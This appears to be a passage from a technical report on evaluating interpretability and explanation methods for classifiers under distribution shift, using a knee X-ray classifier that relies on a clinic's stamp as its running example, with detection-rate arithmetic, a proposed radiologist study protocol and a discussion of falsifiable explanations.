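An explanation's measured value depends on the test distribution, and a test on familiar data can make a very useful explanation look almost worthless. If a radiologist who always knows the right diagnosis assumes that the stamp-reading classifier is right, she correctly predicts its output on 95% of the clinic's films. Learning about the stamp raises this to 100%, a gain of five points. At the hospital that stamps films from only one of its rooms, the same assumption works half the time, so learning about the stamp brings a gain of 50 points.

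### Finding a shortcut that nobody has named

A person may learn to predict a model without noticing that its rule is bad, so researchers also need to measure whether people detect faults. They give people models with and without planted shortcuts, but no list of possible shortcuts, and count how many of each kind people flag. A flag on a faulty model should count only if the person names the actual fault. Adebayo and colleagues measured known and unknown signals separately and found that heat maps did much better when people already suspected the tag, so it matters whether people are given a list.

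The false-alarm rate matters at least as much as the detection rate, because most models may not have a serious shortcut. Suppose people using an explanation method flag 40 of 50 models that have a shortcut and 15 of 50 that don't. Of the 55 flags, 40 are right, or 73%. But suppose only 5% of the models in use have a shortcut. Among 1,000 such models, people would flag 40 of the 50 with a shortcut and 285 of the 950 without one, so only 40 of the 325 flags, about 12%, would be right.

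In general, if π is the share of models with a shortcut, d the detection rate and a the false-alarm rate, the share of correct flags is

πd / (πd + (1 − π)a).

The method in the example still has some use. A flag raises the chance of a shortcut from 5% to 12%, and the absence of a flag lowers it to 1.5%. If checking a flag takes an hour of pasting stamps onto films, it could be worthwhile to check all 325 flagged models to find the 40 faulty ones, but it would not be worthwhile to reject all 325.

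For half the flags to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 4%. Fifty sound models are too few to establish this, because even if people flagged none of them, the true rate could plausibly be almost 6%. Ruling out a rate above 4.2% with 95% confidence would take about 70 sound models without a false alarm. The share of real models with a shortcut, π, is also unknown, so a study should report how the result changes with π.

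### Corrections compared with labels

If people use explanations to correct a model, the natural measure is how much it improves on shifted data for each minute of their time. Let A_q(T) be its accuracy on the new distribution after T minutes of work. The rate of improvement is

(A_q(T) − A_q(0)) / T,

and researchers should compare it with the rate for people who spend the same T minutes labelling examples. The time should include reading the explanations and learning to use the tool. Because one early correction may bring nearly all the benefit, accuracy after 5, 20 and 60 minutes is more informative than a single average.

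The result will depend on where the labels come from. If the extra labelled films come from the clinic, the stamp will still be the better clue, so corrections should easily help more than the extra labels. Labelled films from the new hospital contradict the stamp, so they might help more than corrections. A fair study would test both sources of labels, at least when some films from the new hospital are available.

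The correction experiments described earlier mostly used simulated people, so they had no human time to measure. Chen and colleagues timed people as they edited a model's rules, but no group in their experiment spent the same time labelling examples.

### After an update

An explanation of a model that keeps learning can go out of date. If E_t is a set of rules that describes the model before an update and f_{t+1} is the model afterwards, researchers can measure

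P_q(E_t(x) = f_{t+1}(x)),

the share of new inputs on which the old rules still predict the model's output. A low value means that people need a new explanation. It doesn't mean that the old one was bad, since the update may have removed the stamp rule on purpose.

Researchers could test the explanation method itself by making two model updates with known effects. One removes the model's reliance on the stamp, and the other adds more films but leaves that reliance in place. The description of the evidence should change after the first update and stay the same after the second. Behavioural tests have to confirm both effects, because training can change a heat map without changing what the model relies on.

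Stability alone is a bad target, because a map that highlights the centre of every film would never change. Li, Qiao and colleagues trained networks to give consistent explanations across distributions. One stripped-down version of their method raised consistency by 63.6% over ordinary training, but lowered both accuracy and the deletion-based score. The full method raised consistency by only 26.7%, but improved accuracy and the deletion-based score.

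### A test protocol

A full test of an explanation method for the knee classifier could combine these measures. Radiologists would be assigned at random to five groups, each with the same amount of time:

| Group | What the radiologists get | What the group is for |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Films and the classifier's grades | Shows what people learn without help |
| Explanations | The same, with explanations | Tests the method |
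| Uninformative maps | The same, with maps of the edges in each film | Shows whether any map would help, for example by making people look more carefully |
| Stress tests | Films, grades, and tools for editing films and scoring subgroups | Shows whether a behavioural test would work as well without explanations |
| Both | Explanations and the stress-test tools | Shows whether explanations help people choose better tests |

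The study would then go through these steps:

1. One team trains at least 50 networks with shortcuts and 100 without. The shortcuts differ in kind and strength, and some, such as a slight blur, are hard to see. The team confirms each one by adding it to clean films and keeps the list secret.
2. Another team chooses the shifts, including films from hospitals that supplied no training data. It writes down the main comparisons before anyone sees a result.
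3. The radiologists study several networks each. They then predict the outputs on familiar and shifted films, with the explanations hidden. Half the films are ones that the network gets wrong, so assuming that it is always right doesn't help.
4. They say whether they would release each network and describe any fault in their own words. The researchers count correct detections and false alarms.
5. They try to improve the faulty networks. The outputs-only group labels more films, the groups with maps correct the maps, and the stress-test group adds edited films with labels. The researchers measure accuracy on the unfamiliar hospitals at fixed intervals.
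6. The researchers update the networks, with and without removing the shortcut. The radiologists predict the outputs again, first from memory and then with new explanations.

The stress-test group is the most demanding comparison. If its members find as many shortcuts as the group with explanations, the hospital can do without explanations, even if they are much better than no help. The group with both stress tests and explanations could still do best, since an explanation may suggest which part of the film to edit.

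Using many networks is as important as recruiting many people. Colin and colleagues had about 30 people in each group but only one network per task, so their results don't show how often heat maps would reveal a bias in other networks. The full protocol would also be expensive. Crowdworkers cost Colin and colleagues about $50 for each method and task, and radiologists working for several hours would cost far more. Cheap tests with crowdworkers could first eliminate methods that don't help even on easy tasks.

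### Explanations as predictions

Some researchers argue that an explanation should work like a scientific hypothesis. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) write in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that an explanation should be falsifiable, reproducible across repeated runs and small changes, and able to predict failures that nobody has yet observed.

They illustrate this with a model that translates English into Spanish, where the word for "doctor" needs a gender. In the imagined training data, all doctors are men and all men are doctors. A neuron that is active whenever the model chooses the masculine form could therefore represent "doctor" or "male", and developers can't tell which from the training data. They would need a case such as a female doctor or a male nurse, where the two interpretations lead to different predictions. Developers may want to intervene if the neuron represents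 "doctor", because the model is then choosing gender by profession, but the neuron's activity is harmless if it represents "male".

Lee and colleagues judge that none of four families of methods meets all three standards. They consider concept bottlenecks falsifiable but not predictive, say that sparse autoencoders are not reproducible, and find that attention weights meet none of the standards. As an example of poor reproducibility, they cite a feature for refusing requests that researchers found in chat data but that did not carry over to web text. These are judgements rather than measurements, and their view that probes are reproducible seems generous, since a probe performed badly on a new currency sign in Huang and colleagues' experiment.

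*Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (Biderman, Khan and colleagues, 2026) also calls for predictions, but about training. It describes a finished model as a snapshot of a changing process. An explanation of one snapshot may not apply to another, because findings can vary with the random seed or small differences in the data. An account of why training produces a behaviour could apply to every model from that process, which would be especially useful for a classifier that changes every week. Developers can already forecast a language model's training loss from its size and computing budget, and Biderman and colleagues want similar forecasts for properties such as bias and robustness.

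They warn, however, that someone can predict a property by fitting a curve to past training runs without understanding what causes it. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues, for example, forecast a model's rule from its attention heads, some of which worked against the behaviour they predicted.

### Does the chosen shift become another benchmark?

All these measures need shifted data, and someone has to choose the shift. Once researchers publish test data from a set of unfamiliar hospitals, developers can adjust their explanation methods until the methods score well on it. Song and colleagues' blurred maps show how easily a score can improve this way without the explanations getting better. Lai and colleagues already considered it a significant challenge to evaluate how well people generalise beyond the training data.

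Keeping some shifts secret and replacing them regularly makes this kind of adjustment harder, but it doesn't solve the sampling problem. Suppose researchers draw 20 hospitals at random and measure how accurately an explanation predicts the classifier at each one. Hoeffding's inequality applies again, but now n is the number of hospitals. With 95% confidence, the average over the 20 could differ from the average over all hospitals by up to 30 percentage points, however many films each one supplies. The real error will be smaller if hospitals are similar, but researchers would have to show that they are. The sample also can't include a hospital that opens next year with a new kind of scanner.

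This objection applies less to specific predictions than to an average score. Suppose an engineer concludes from an explanation that the classifier will call healthy knees arthritic when the X-ray shows the clinic's initials and miss arthritis when it doesn't. Any hospital that adopts the classifier can check this on a few dozen of its own X-rays, even if nobody had that hospital in mind when the engineer made the prediction.
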